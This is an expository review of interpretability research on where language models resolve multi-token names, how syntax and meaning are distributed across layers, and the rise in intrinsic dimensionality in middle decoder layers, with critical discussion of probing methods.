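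They also compared the generated descriptions of 200 popular and 200 obscure subjects with the opening descriptions on Wikipedia. In the Vicuna models, similarity rose over the first five layers and then slowly declined, possibly because traces of the placeholder in the second prompt interfered. Obscure subjects scored much lower throughout.

Names therefore resolve at roughly the depth where the identity of their tokens fades, which fits the idea that one process causes both. The match is only suggestive, because the experiments used different models and names. The attributes rate also keeps rising until much later, although the logit lens is unreliable in early layers and may miss facts that are already there. Stronger evidence would come from measuring both effects in one model and checking whether the names that resolve sooner also lose their token identity sooner.

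### Are the tokens really gone?

In a strict sense, no information about the prompt is lost. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that two different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states at their last token. Their proof covers decoders with smooth activation functions, randomly initialized and trained by gradient descent for a finite number of steps.

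The argument considers the squared distance between the two hidden states as a function of the model's weights $\theta$:

$$d(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

where $r(s;\theta)$ is the last hidden state for prompt $s$. This function is analytic, a strong form of smoothness, which means that it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights for which the two states differ, which rules out the first possibility. Random initial weights then have zero probability of landing in the exceptional set, and training does not push them into it. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two prompts with the same state. In the smallest GPT-2, the minimum distance between prompts even grew with depth.

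So the state at "Wars" still differs depending on whether "Star" or some other word came before it. But the theorem doesn't establish how hard it is to identify that word from the state. Nikolaou and colleagues also give an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt, but it requires the hidden states at every position. They leave efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work. As with V-information, whether the earlier word can be recovered in practice depends on what the reader of the state can compute.

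A linear probe can miss information in a hidden state that the model itself can use. Ghandeharioun and colleagues took GPT-J's hidden states at the last token of country names and inserted them into a prompt that asked for the currency. Averaged over layers, the model answered correctly 51% of the time, while a linear probe was correct 18% of the time. The probe had few training examples, so this comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference.

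In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) used the model itself to decode names from its hidden states. For each layer, they trained a single input vector that prompts the model to write out a name from only the hidden state at the name's last token. The best Pythia and Phi models (Phi is Microsoft's family of small models) reproduced up to 65% of names exactly, even though 87% of the names had two or more tokens. States from the middle layers worked best. If these models behave like Llama, those layers come after the point where linear probes fail.

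Morand and colleagues also trained the same method to reproduce random sequences of three tokens, and Phi-2 got only 9% of them right. Linear probes on Llama-2's states show roughly the reverse pattern, reading previous tokens better at ordinary positions than at the end of a name. A name's frequency in the training data mattered more than its number of tokens.

The simplest explanation is that the state identifies the person or place, and the model then spells the name from memory. If the state held a list of tokens, random sequences should have been about as easy to reconstruct as names. This supports the idea that a concept replaces the tokens, but "erasure" is a misleading word, because the tokens of many names can still be worked out from what remains. When the original text was also available, exact reconstruction by Phi-2 rose from 64% to 93%, so the model can also get the name from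 somewhere other than the last hidden state.

Alternatively, the tokens may still be linearly readable in a different format. Feucht and colleagues trained their probes on all kinds of positions, only a minority of which are the ends of names. If the model encodes the current token differently there, the probes would miss it. The format does change across BERT's layers. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) reports that most tokens remain identifiable throughout, but that a decoder trained on layer 1 identifies fewer than 70% of tokens at layers 11 and 12. Training a probe only on the last tokens of names would help test this possibility.

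### Copying the wording or the meaning

A model needs the tokens of "Star Wars" to repeat the name, but mainly its meaning to translate it. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found that different attention heads handle these two tasks.

Feucht and colleagues gave four models a series of random tokens followed by a name, then the same random tokens again, so that the name should come next. They copied one head's output at the end of this prompt into a run on a prompt with a different first half. A head that carries only the next token should raise the probability of the name's first token but have little effect on the second. Some heads also raised the probability of the second token, and did so at least three times as much for names as for random tokens. Feucht and colleagues call these concept induction heads. These heads are mostly in early to middle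 layers and tend to attend to the last token of a name. Token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, attend to the specific token that comes next.

Disabling each group in Llama-2-7B had nearly opposite effects:

| Task | Concept heads disabled | Token heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little effect |
| Copying nonsense | Little effect | Fails |
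| Copying English words | Little effect | Little effect |

The model can copy English words by wording or by meaning, so it can still copy them when one of these methods is disabled. With 32 token heads disabled, Llama-2-7B began to paraphrase. When asked to copy a sentence that begins "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines", it wrote "I have reread my comments on his lines". Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent single line.

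The information that concept heads carry does not seem tied to a particular wording. Feucht and colleagues took the heads' outputs from a prompt that translates a Spanish word into Italian and inserted them into a prompt that translates a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then tended to write the Chinese translation of the Spanish word.

The separation was weaker in Pythia-6.9B, where disabling token heads also damaged translation. Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the other three models, so the two routes may separate only with more training.

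Both kinds of information can also be present in one hidden state. An attention head multiplies each state it reads by two fixed matrices, $V$ and $O$, and their product determines what it can copy. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, added up these products for the 80 strongest concept heads $C$:

$$L_C = \sum_{h \in C} O_h V_h$$

They then used $L_C$ to filter Llama-2-7B's states at the last token of each word. Sums such as "Athens" minus "Greece" plus "China" came closest to the right capital 47% of the time in the raw states and 80% of the time after filtering. A filter made from token heads worked better for changes of spelling, such as "code" to "coding". A property can therefore still be present in a state but be hard to read because other information interferes with it. The experiment did not test split words separately, so it does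 not settle the case of "Star Wars".

The erasure of token identity at "Wars" may matter little in everyday copying. Token heads can still read "Star" at its own position. They would have to get "Wars" from the position where the probes fail, but a model that has learned the film's name could also predict "Wars" after writing "Star".

A model's answer can also refer to the right person without repeating the name as it was given. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, gave Qwen3-8B prompts that state a person's name and then ask for it. They let the position that produces the answer attend to the name, but blocked the other words in the prompt from doing so. Almost half the time, the model gave another version of the name, such as "George" for "Orwell". That share slightly overstates how often the original wording was lost, because it includes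 answers such as "J. R. R. Tolkien" for "Tolkien", which contain the original.

In two of the five prompt types, the model often failed to name the right person. In both, letting the other words attend to the name only in layers 5 and 6 restored much of the exact copying. But when He and colleagues blocked the answer position from attending to the name, the model could almost never recover the name from the other words. Those words apparently help later layers find and copy the name without storing it themselves.

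## Which layer is best for which task: from BERT to larger models

Besides working out split words and names, a model may need to find a verb's subject or the person that "him" refers to. Researchers often say the layers handle these tasks in a fixed order, with grammar near the input and meaning in later layers. This description comes mainly from two 2019 studies of BERT. Later tests, some on much larger models, support only parts of it.

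### The order reported in BERT

Language software once commonly ran as a pipeline. One program labelled each word's part of speech, another parsed the sentence, and later ones worked out who did what to whom. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, asked whether BERT's layers follow the same sequence. They trained probes on eight tasks:

| Task | Example of what the probe must decide |
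|---|---|
| Part of speech | Is "smoked" a noun or a verb? |
| Constituents | What kind of phrase is "in the playoffs"? |
| Dependencies | What is the grammatical relation of "he" to "smoked"? |
| Entities | Is "Toronto" a place or an organisation? |
| Semantic roles | In "he smoked Toronto", is Toronto the one acting or the one acted on? |
| Coreference | Do "him" and "the hurt man" refer to the same person? |
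| Semantic proto-roles | Does someone in the sentence act deliberately? |
| Relation classification | Is one thing the cause of the other? |

Each probe receives only the hidden states of the words it labels, so any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must already be in those states.

Tenney and colleagues located each task in two ways. One was to let the probe read a mixture of all the layers:

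$$h_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s^{(\ell)} h_i^{(\ell)}$$

The weights $s^{(\ell)}$ are positive and add up to one, and $\gamma$ rescales the result. The probe learns them during its own training, so a large weight marks a layer that was useful for the task. The average layer number under these weights, $\sum_\ell \ell\, s^{(\ell)}$, is the task's centre of gravity.

The other way was to train a series of probes. The first reads only the embeddings, the next reads a mixture of the embeddings and layer 1, and so on up the network. As in conditional probing, a layer gets credit only for what it adds. If $\Delta^{(\ell)}$ is the improvement in score when layer $\ell$ joins the mixture, the expected layer is

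$$\bar{E}_\Delta = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,\Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

In the 24-layer BERT, part of speech came earliest, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The 12-layer version showed the same general order at similar relative depths. Entities fit this order less well, because layer 1 resolved many of them and the rest were resolved gradually across the whole network. Performance on proto-roles and relations improved gradually across nearly all the layers.

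*What Does BERT Learn about the Structure of Language?* (Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, 2019) reports a similar order, with surface features such as sentence length in the bottom layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top.

Tenney and colleagues stressed that their order holds only on average. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the entity probe for the 12-layer BERT first labelled "toronto" a place, then switched to an organisation (the sports team) over layers 3 to 7. According to their conference poster, the semantic-role probe had already identified Toronto as the thing "smoked" by layer 2 or 3. They infer that BERT revised the entity type after working out the role, which would reverse the usual order. The inference is plausible, but two separate probes made these predictions, so the timing alone cannot show that one result led to the other.

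### How an average layer can mislead

The two methods place the same tasks at very different depths. In the 24-layer BERT, most improvements came in layers 1 to 7, but the mixture weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues explain that BERT resolves most examples in early layers using shallow cues, but needs many more layers for hard ones. A limitation of the expected layer is that it averages over easy and hard examples.

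Here is an invented case, with the points that each layer of a 12-layer model adds to the score on four tasks:

| Task | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 6 | Layer 11 | Expected layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| B | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3.0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
| D | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6.0 |

Most of the gain on both A and B comes at layer 1, but B's average is nearly two layers later, which suggests that the model resolves B later. B's average is layer 3, where its score doesn't improve at all. C and D have the same average, although all of C's gain comes at one layer, while half of D's comes before that layer and half after it. The average can even fall below layer 1. If a task gains 8 points at layer 1 and 4 at layer 6, then loses 2 at layer 12 because the extra input makes the probe overfit, the expected layer is (8 + 24 − 24) / 10 = 0.8. Such losses did occur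 in BERT's last one or two layers.

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, argue that something like the contrast between A and B accounts for the published order. In six of the eight tasks, the largest single improvement came at layer 1, and in the other two it came by layer 4. The tasks differ mainly in how much they improve at later layers. The pipeline order correlated with expected layer (0.93), but it also correlated with how concentrated the improvements were in a few layers (−0.87). Its correlation with the centre of gravity was only 0.32, which could easily be chance with eight tasks. The data are therefore also consistent with grammar and meaning being processed in parallel throughout the network, with meaning spread more evenly across layers.

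Niu and colleagues also object that layer numbers are ordinal, like places in a race, so averaging them is a fallacy. I think this objection would go too far only if every layer did the same amount of work. But layer numbers do count steps of computation, and an average number of steps is meaningful.

The objection is partly valid because one layer can contribute far more than the next. In practice, a few hard examples resolved near the top layers matter more, because they can shift the average by several layers.

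Their reanalysis of Jawahar and colleagues is simpler, because it uses the single best layer for each of ten tasks:

| Level | Best of BERT's 12 layers |
|---|---|
| Surface | Sentence length 3, word content 4 |
| Syntax | Depth of the parse tree 6, main phrases 7, swapped neighbouring words 9 |
| Semantics | Number of the subject 6, number of the object 7, tense 9, swapped clauses 9, replaced word 12 |

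The surface tasks do peak first. Without them, the rank correlation between level and layer drops from 0.60 to 0.27, and only the replaced-word task supports the claim that semantics is at the top. Labelling tense and number as semantic is also debatable, since many linguists would count them as grammar. For tense, accuracy differs by at most 0.3 percentage points across layers 6 to 11.

Small differences in accuracy between layers can depend on the probe's random starting point. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) reports that in part-of-speech tagging, layer 1 scored 97.48% and layer 2 scored 97.31% with one random seed, but with another seed layer 1 scored 97.38% and layer 2 scored 97.48%. Ranking the layers by the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states gave a stable order across seeds.

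The best layer also varies between sentences. Niu and colleagues trained a probe that weights every layer and every word separately for each sentence. Depending on the task, the layer given the most weight had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 2.4 layers across sentences. The choice of word was much steadier. To find the tense, for instance, the probe relied on the verb at every layer. The exception was parse-tree depth, for which prepositions mattered most around layer 3 and nouns around layer 7, even though the supposed pipeline puts both at the same level.

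### Fifty-eight properties of words in ten models

BERT is small and old by current standards. *Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) tested five encoders with up to 570 million parameters and five decoders with 14 to 32 billion. It used 58 properties of English words, including how often a word occurs, how early in life people learn it, how pleasant or concrete they find it, and how strongly they associate it with taste or hand movements. Most of the values come from human ratings or reaction times.

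They extracted a vector for each word in three ways: from the word alone, from the question "What is the meaning of the word [word]?", and by averaging its hidden states over 50 sentences from the web. A linear probe then predicted each property at each layer. To summarise a property's depth, they calculated a centre of mass:

$$\text{COM} = \frac{\sum_{\ell} (\ell/L)\,\Delta R^2_{\ell}}{\sum_{\ell} \Delta R^2_{\ell}}$$

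Here $\Delta R^2_\ell$ is the selectivity at layer $\ell$ minus that of the worst layer. The subtraction keeps selectivity that is constant across layers from pulling the average for every property towards the middle layers. The measure is still an average and can mislead in the same way as the expected layer.

Frequency and other usage properties had earlier centres of mass than emotional, sensory and social properties when vectors were averaged over sentences. The rank correlation between any two models' orderings of the properties was above 0.3, and it exceeded 0.7 for some pairs of the same type. A correlation of 0.3 is weak, so encoders and decoders agree more on the general tendency than on the detailed order. All the encoders are also far smaller than the decoders, so it is hard to tell whether the difference comes from the type of model or its size.

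The method of extracting the vectors mattered about as much as the choice of model. Vectors for words on their own had later and sharper peaks. Vectors for words in context had much flatter profiles, which stayed at 80 to 90% of the maximum through large parts of the network, so the exact position of their peak means little. Context also made all 58 properties easier to read from the vectors.

The final layer never had the highest selectivity for any property in any model. This result is more convincing for decoders than for encoders because of how the study defines selectivity, which is a probe's $R^2$ on the real ratings minus the $R^2$ of a probe trained on shuffled ratings. Memorisation helped probes on Hewitt and Liang's control task, but it cannot help here because the test words are new. A probe trained on shuffled ratings can therefore only do badly, and its $R^2$ ranged from −0.58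 to −0.01. Subtracting a negative number raises the score, so selectivity favours layers where the probe overfits more. For example, a layer with a real $R^2$ of 0.50 and a shuffled one of −0.10 would score 0.60, beating a layer with 0.55 and −0.01, which would score 0.56.

In the encoders, 7% of the best layers by selectivity were in the last fifth of the network, compared with 30% of the best layers by ordinary $R^2$. In the decoders, less than 1% were there on either measure, which fits the decoders' task of predicting the next token.

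### Objects, relations and analogies in Llama

*Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* (Bogdan, 2025) compared properties that depend on one, two or four items, because ratings of single words cannot show where a model combines several words.

In the single-item tests, the model read texts such as "An apple", and a classifier predicted from the hidden state whether the object was edible or had any of 19 other common features. In the two-item tests, the classifier predicted whether an object was likely in a scene, whether two things such as a church and an organ were related, and whether an animal would eat a food. For the food test, Bogdan trained the classifier on herbivores and tested it on carnivores, or the reverse, so it could not succeed by memorising which foods go with "yes". The four-item tests used analogies such as "Like a seed and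 a tree, an egg and a chicken". In the hard version, the invalid analogies swapped only the last two words, so both halves still contained related things and the error could be detected only by comparing the halves.

| Model | Property | Best layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) | Single objects | 2–7 | 0.07–0.25 |
| | Relations between two items | 8–12 | 0.29–0.43 |
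| | Analogies among four items | 10–15 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (80 layers) | Relations and analogies, first peak | 12–16 | 0.15–0.20 |
| | Relations and analogies, second peak | 25–33 | 0.31–0.41 |

In the small model, single objects clearly come in earlier layers than relations. It is much less certain that relations come before analogies, because their layer ranges overlap and the analogy test used only fifty base analogies. The best layer for grammar depended on the feature. Classifiers for past, present and future tense did best at layers 3 to 5, while those separating simple from perfect tenses improved until layer 14 and then stayed at their maximum.

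The large model had two peaks in all four of the relation and analogy tests. For relations, the second peak matches the relative depth of the small model's only peak, so the early peak seems to be the new one. Bogdan suggests that one series of layers may process short stretches of text and feed another that handles the wider context. Alternatively, the model may return to its first results and update them with information from the whole text. The study treats the double peak as an effect of scale, but the large model was also instruction-tuned, which could contribute.

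The peaks are clearest in the attention and MLP outputs. A dip between peaks means that those layers add less information about the relation, but the model may still retain it.

Bogdan also added about 100 words of unrelated filler after each short text and read the hidden state at the last word. Classifiers could still detect properties such as whether the two items at the start were related, but they did best at deeper layers, around layer 35 in the residual stream of the large model. The filler put the relevant text further back without making the property more abstract. A late peak can therefore reflect how far information has had to travel through the text, which is a problem for any account that treats depth as a scale of abstraction.

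### Comparing sentences without training a probe

Some of these difficulties come from the probes, which can overfit or give different results with different seeds. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) instead compared which sentences lie close together in DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*. They paired about 2,000 short English sentences with "syntax twins", sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but an unrelated meaning. For example, the twin of "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" is "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They also paired each sentence with a paraphrase that uses a different structure.

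Call the original sentences set $A$ and their twins or paraphrases set $B$. For each sentence $i$, find its nearest neighbour in $A$, then see how close the partners of those two sentences are in $B$. If they are also nearest neighbours, the rank $r_i^B$ is 1. Doing the same in the other direction gives $r_i^A$. For $N$ sentences,

$$\text{Similarity} = 1 - \frac{1}{N^2} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( r_i^B + r_i^A \right)$$

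The result is close to 1 if both sets have the same neighbours, and about 0 if the sets are unrelated, because the average rank is then about $N/2$. Since it uses only ranks, a shift shared by all the vectors does not change it. The researchers also clipped extreme values, so rogue dimensions should affect it less than they affect raw cosine similarity.

When the researchers concatenated the vectors of each sentence's last six tokens, syntax twins scored above 0.7 at every layer. Paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and dropped clearly only at the last layer. In this test, meaning therefore appears later than syntax but does not replace it. Qwen2-7B behaved similarly. In Gemma3-12B, paraphrase similarity peaked much earlier and then fell to a minimum, so the depth of the "semantic" layers varies even among recent decoders.

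The high score for syntax in early layers may reflect familiar sequences of word types rather than any structure the model has worked out. A word's part of speech can largely be read from its embedding. In Tenney and colleagues' data, a probe without any context labelled 89% of words correctly. Syntax twins also have their articles and prepositions in the same places. A stricter test would use twins that share a parse but differ in their sequence of parts of speech.

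Acevedo and colleagues then tried to remove one kind of information at a time. Averaging the vectors of a sentence's translations into six languages should keep the meaning and lose most of the wording. Averaging the vectors of many sentences with the same parts of speech should keep the syntax. Removing a sentence's component along the translation average greatly reduced its similarity to its paraphrase, but left its similarity to a sentence with the same syntax largely intact. Removing the syntax average also made paraphrases less similar. However, when they searched for each sentence's paraphrase by cosine similarity, removing syntax raised the success rate from 85% to 90%. Both tests support the claim that syntax is largely independent of meaning in these vectors, but whether meaning appears to depend partly on syntax varies with the measure.

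Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026), in *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, used the lengths of the vectors as well as their directions. For each token in a paragraph, they measured how well the other vectors' cosine similarity to it predicts their length. The token is a "repelling magnet" if vectors pointing in a similar direction to its own tend to be short, and an "attracting" one if they tend to be long. These terms describe a correlation, and the token doesn't necessarily cause the lengths.

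In BERT, GPT-2 and three newer decoders, the repelling tokens in early layers were mostly function words such as "the" and "of". The correlation between magnetism and word type was as high as 0.8 in these layers and declined with depth. This is evidence that the models separate function words from content words early, but weaker evidence that they process syntax early, because the embedding of "the" already identifies it as a function word.

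To test whether the magnets matter, Liu and colleagues replaced them with zeros in versions of BERT trained for two tasks:

| Tokens removed | Part-of-speech accuracy (%) | Sentiment accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, repelling | 6.8 | 61.1 |
| Layer 1, same number at random | 74.0 | 77.9 |
| Layer 12, attracting | 90.2 | 69.6 |
| Layer 12, same number at random | 92.9 | 90.4 |

The kind of token removed changes along with the layer, so these results are weaker evidence for syntax early and semantics late than they appear. Function words help identify the part of speech of their neighbours but reveal little about whether a review is positive, so removing them should hurt tagging more than sentiment classification at any depth where the model still uses them. Removing the same words at several depths would separate the effect of token type from the effect of layer. At layers 10 and 11,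 part-of-speech accuracy was exactly 94.9% whether the researchers removed magnets or random tokens, probably because the tagging model had few or no strongly attracting tokens there to remove.

### Which parts of the order hold up

The most robust finding is that information about single words becomes readable in earlier layers than information that depends on combining them. In BERT, sentence length and word content become readable before the properties tested in the other tasks. The same is true of single objects before relations in Llama, and of word frequency before emotional tone across ten models. In DeepSeek-V3, the representations of paraphrases become similar only after several layers, a ​result that was measured without a trained probe. In RoBERTa, the first layer supplied most of what context adds about part of speech but almost nothing of what it adds about sentiment.

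The order of the finer steps within grammar is much less certain. The order from part of speech to dependencies depends heavily on averaging, and both tasks gain most from the first few layers. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found roughly the same sequence in a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one, but the best layers were consistently earlier in the multilingual model, and there was no neat order within part-of-speech tagging itself.

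The idea that semantics is found in the top layers has the weakest support. In recent decoders, meaning is usually easiest to read from the middle layers, which also do well on general embedding benchmarks. But researchers most often find syntax there too. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 studies, and middle layers were the most common answer among the 56 that used probes to locate syntactic information. That consensus relies heavily on BERT and its variants, which supplied 58% of all the results in the review. The boundary between "middle" and "upper" layers also varied from study to study.

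A property may be easiest to read at one layer but matter most to the model's predictions at another. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed a property from one layer of BERT at a time and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. For named entities, the last layers mattered most, which broadly fits the pipeline. Part of speech was readable with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but removing it did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12 when BERT had to fill in a hidden word, and at layer 11 when the word was visible.

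## The rise in dimensionality around the middle layers

A probe can find only the properties that researchers have thought to label. Researchers can avoid this limit by running thousands of texts through a model, treating each hidden state as a point in space, and measuring how the cloud of points changes shape from layer to layer. In several decoders, the cloud spreads into many more independent directions around the middle layers, at about the depth where probes for syntax and meaning score highest. Researchers disagree about whether abstraction is associated with this expansion or with the contraction that follows.

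### Estimating dimension from distances

A point on a crumpled sheet of paper has three coordinates in the room, but two numbers are enough to locate it on the sheet, so the sheet's intrinsic dimension is two. A method based only on straight directions, such as principal component analysis, would give three. Hidden states are similar. In Llama-3-8B, each one consists of 4,096 numbers, but these depend on each other so heavily that some tens of numbers would be enough to locate a state among its neighbours.

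Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, estimate the intrinsic dimension $d$ from the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ between each point and its two nearest neighbours. If the points are evenly dense in that small region, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to lie anywhere in the ball of radius $r_2$. The volume of a ball grows as its radius to the power $d$, so the probability that $r_2/r_1$ exceeds some number $m$ is a ratio of two volumes:

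$$P\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} > m\right) = \frac{(r_2/m)^d}{r_2^d} = m^{-d}$$

Setting this to one half gives a median ratio of $2^{1/d}$. On a line, the second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first. On a sheet it is 41% further away, in ten dimensions 7%, and in fifty dimensions only 1.4%. Given the ratios $\mu_i = r_2/r_1$ at $N$ points, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the dimension is

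$$\hat{d} = \frac{N}{\sum_{i} \ln \mu_i}$$

A point's two nearest neighbours are so close that noise can distort the dimension estimate, much as paper looks three-dimensional under a microscope. A later estimator called GRIDE compares the distances to the $k$-th and $2k$-th neighbours. The estimate reflects noise if $k$ is too small and folds in the surface the data lie on if $k$ is too large. Researchers therefore look for a range of $k$ over which the estimate barely changes.

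Two layers can have the same dimension and still place different texts close together. Information imbalance tests for this. It uses the same neighbour ranks as Acevedo and colleagues' similarity score, but in one direction at a time. If $r_i^B$ is the rank in layer $B$ of text $i$'s nearest neighbour in layer $A$, then for $N$ texts

$$\Delta(A \to B) = \frac{2}{N^2} \sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i^B$$

The result is close to 0 if neighbours in $A$ are also neighbours in $B$, and close to 1 if neighbours in $A$ are no more likely than other points to be neighbours in $B$. The direction matters because one layer can contain the information in another without the reverse being true. Suppose $A$ places cities by latitude and longitude, and $B$ by latitude alone. Neighbours in $A$ are also close in $B$, but Madrid and Beijing are close in $B$ and far apart in $A$.

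### The peak in decoders

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) applied both measures to five decoders: Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B, Mistral-7B and OPT-6.7B. Each has 32 layers and 6.5 to 8 billion parameters. They took 50,000 sequences of 20 words or punctuation marks from each of three text collections and recorded the hidden state at the last token of each sequence.

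In four of the models, a phase of high dimensionality began at about layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. A second peak followed near the end of every model, usually lower than the first, though in OLMo the two were equally high. The main peak also appeared in smaller and larger Pythia models.

Untrained models lack the peak, and in Pythia it grew over the course of training, so the architecture alone does not produce it. The variety of words in the texts is not enough to produce it either, because the dimension stayed low in all layers when Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words of each collection. But shuffling destroys both grammar and meaning, so this control cannot show which of them the peak depends on.

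Texts that were neighbours at the peak were mostly not neighbours in the first layer. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the peak layers no longer contain the information in the initial representation. Taken literally, this is too strong, because Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost surely have different hidden states. Part of the change in neighbours would also be expected in any layer that uses context. In the first layer, the state at the last token depends mainly on that token, so a later state that includes information from the other 19 words should have different neighbours.

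Texts that were neighbours at one model's peak in dimensionality tended to be neighbours at another's, even though the models differ in design and training data. This agreement sometimes appeared outside the peaks too, so it does not require high dimensionality.

To find out what the peak layers represent, Cheng and colleagues trained small nonlinear probes on five of the ten tasks that Jawahar and colleagues had used on BERT:

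| Task | What the probe must decide | Around the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | How many tokens the sentence has | Accuracy falls |
| Word content | Which of 1,000 words it contains | Accuracy is low, then partly recovers |
| Swapped neighbouring words | Whether two adjacent words have changed places | Accuracy reaches its plateau |
| Swapped clauses | Whether two joined clauses are in the wrong order | Accuracy reaches its plateau |
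| Replaced word | Whether a random noun or verb has replaced the original | Accuracy reaches its plateau |

In OPT, the peak came later, and so did the loss of information about sentence length and the plateau, so the match is less likely to be a coincidence of layer numbers. Linear classifiers for film review sentiment and toxic comments also plateaued within the peak. Word content recovers after the peak, which fits the decoder's task, since the model eventually has to choose a particular next token.

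The three tasks that support the claim about syntax and meaning all involve detecting altered sentences. For example, "The people needed a sense of chalk and tranquility" contains a replaced word. A hidden state that encoded only how unexpected the text was might be enough for high accuracy on all three, even if it didn't represent the sentence's structure. Cheng and colleagues left out the other five tasks, three because accuracy was near its maximum in every layer and two because the results were hard to interpret. One of those two, predicting the depth of the parse tree, would have tested syntax more directly.

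### Does a better model have an earlier peak?

Cheng and colleagues also compared the peak with each model's average surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct next token, which is lower for better models. Models whose peak started earlier tended to have lower surprisal (a rank correlation of 0.65, $p = 0.01$). There was weaker evidence that models with a higher peak did too (−0.46, $p = 0.09$). Cheng and colleagues suggest that a model that finishes analysing the text sooner has more layers left for refining its prediction.

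These correlations are based on 15 points, one for each combination of five models and three text collections. The three points for each model are not independent, so the effective sample is closer to five. Four of the models start their peak at nearly the same layer, so the fifth, OPT, may alone account for much of the correlation with onset.

The peak is better established than its relation to model quality. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the dimension rose and then fell in six smaller models, peaking at about 19 to 22 whether the hidden states had 768 numbers or 2,048. In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026), Baroni, Cheng and colleagues found the peak in six decoders with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including three that were not in the earlier study.

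To study particular sentence structures, Baroni and colleagues then built pairs of sentences that differed only in their conjunctions. "The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting" has a flat structure, while replacing "and" with "that" nests the second clause inside the first. In five of the six models, the dimension curves for flat and nested sentences overlapped in early layers and separated at or just before the peak for ordinary text. From there on, the nested sentences had the higher dimension. The conjunctions differ from the start, so that difference cannot explain why the curves separate only at that depth.

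Other kinds of complexity were not linked to the peak in the same way. Sentences such as "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting" are harder for people than versions with the same clause at the end. These harder sentences had a higher dimension mainly before the peak, and in four models they had a lower one after it. Ambiguous sentences had a slightly higher dimension than unambiguous ones at most depths. The peak therefore seems to coincide with the processing of nested structure in particular, rather than with sentence complexity in general.

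### Prompt entropy and the best layer for embeddings

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, describe the middle layers of decoders as compressed. Their main measure is prompt entropy, which compares the tokens within one prompt. Stack the hidden states of the prompt's tokens as the rows of a matrix $Z$, and let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of $ZZ^{\top}$. Each eigenvalue is the total squared length of the vectors along one of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing by their sum gives shares $p_i$, from which the entropy follows:

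$$S_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha} \log \sum_i p_i^{\alpha}, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

Skean and colleagues mostly use the limit as $\alpha$ approaches 1, which is the ordinary entropy $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$. Two vectors of equal length at right angles have shares of one half each, so the entropy is 1 bit. If both vectors point the same way, one direction has the entire share and the entropy is 0.

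In Pythia-410M, prompt entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers and rose again towards the end. The drop developed during training and was deeper in larger Pythia models. BERT's entropy stayed high throughout. Mamba, which uses recurrence instead of attention, had a much flatter profile than Pythia.

The same study tested the layers on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark. These tasks use a model's hidden states as general-purpose descriptions of texts, for example to classify the texts or group them by topic. On average, the best intermediate layer beat the final layer by 2% to 16%, depending on the model. The earlier *Does Representation Matter?* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2024) gives some of the underlying scores. Pythia-410M averaged 49.8% with its last layer and 53.3% with its best, and a small Mamba model averaged 46.9% and 50.9%.

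Choosing the best layer after seeing the scores slightly exaggerates its advantage over the last layer, because the best of many layers can never do worse than the last one. Similarly, the last layer of Pythia-410M was not the best on 96.6% of tasks, which means little because the figure would be about 96% if the best of the model's 24 layers were random. The average score over all tasks is better evidence, and it tends to be highest around the middle of the network.

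It is less clear that compression causes this advantage. Mamba gained about as much as Pythia from using an intermediate layer, although it compresses much less. BERT's intermediate layers also outperform its last layer, with little compression. All three models are trained to predict tokens, and a last layer specialised for that task would explain the pattern without compression.

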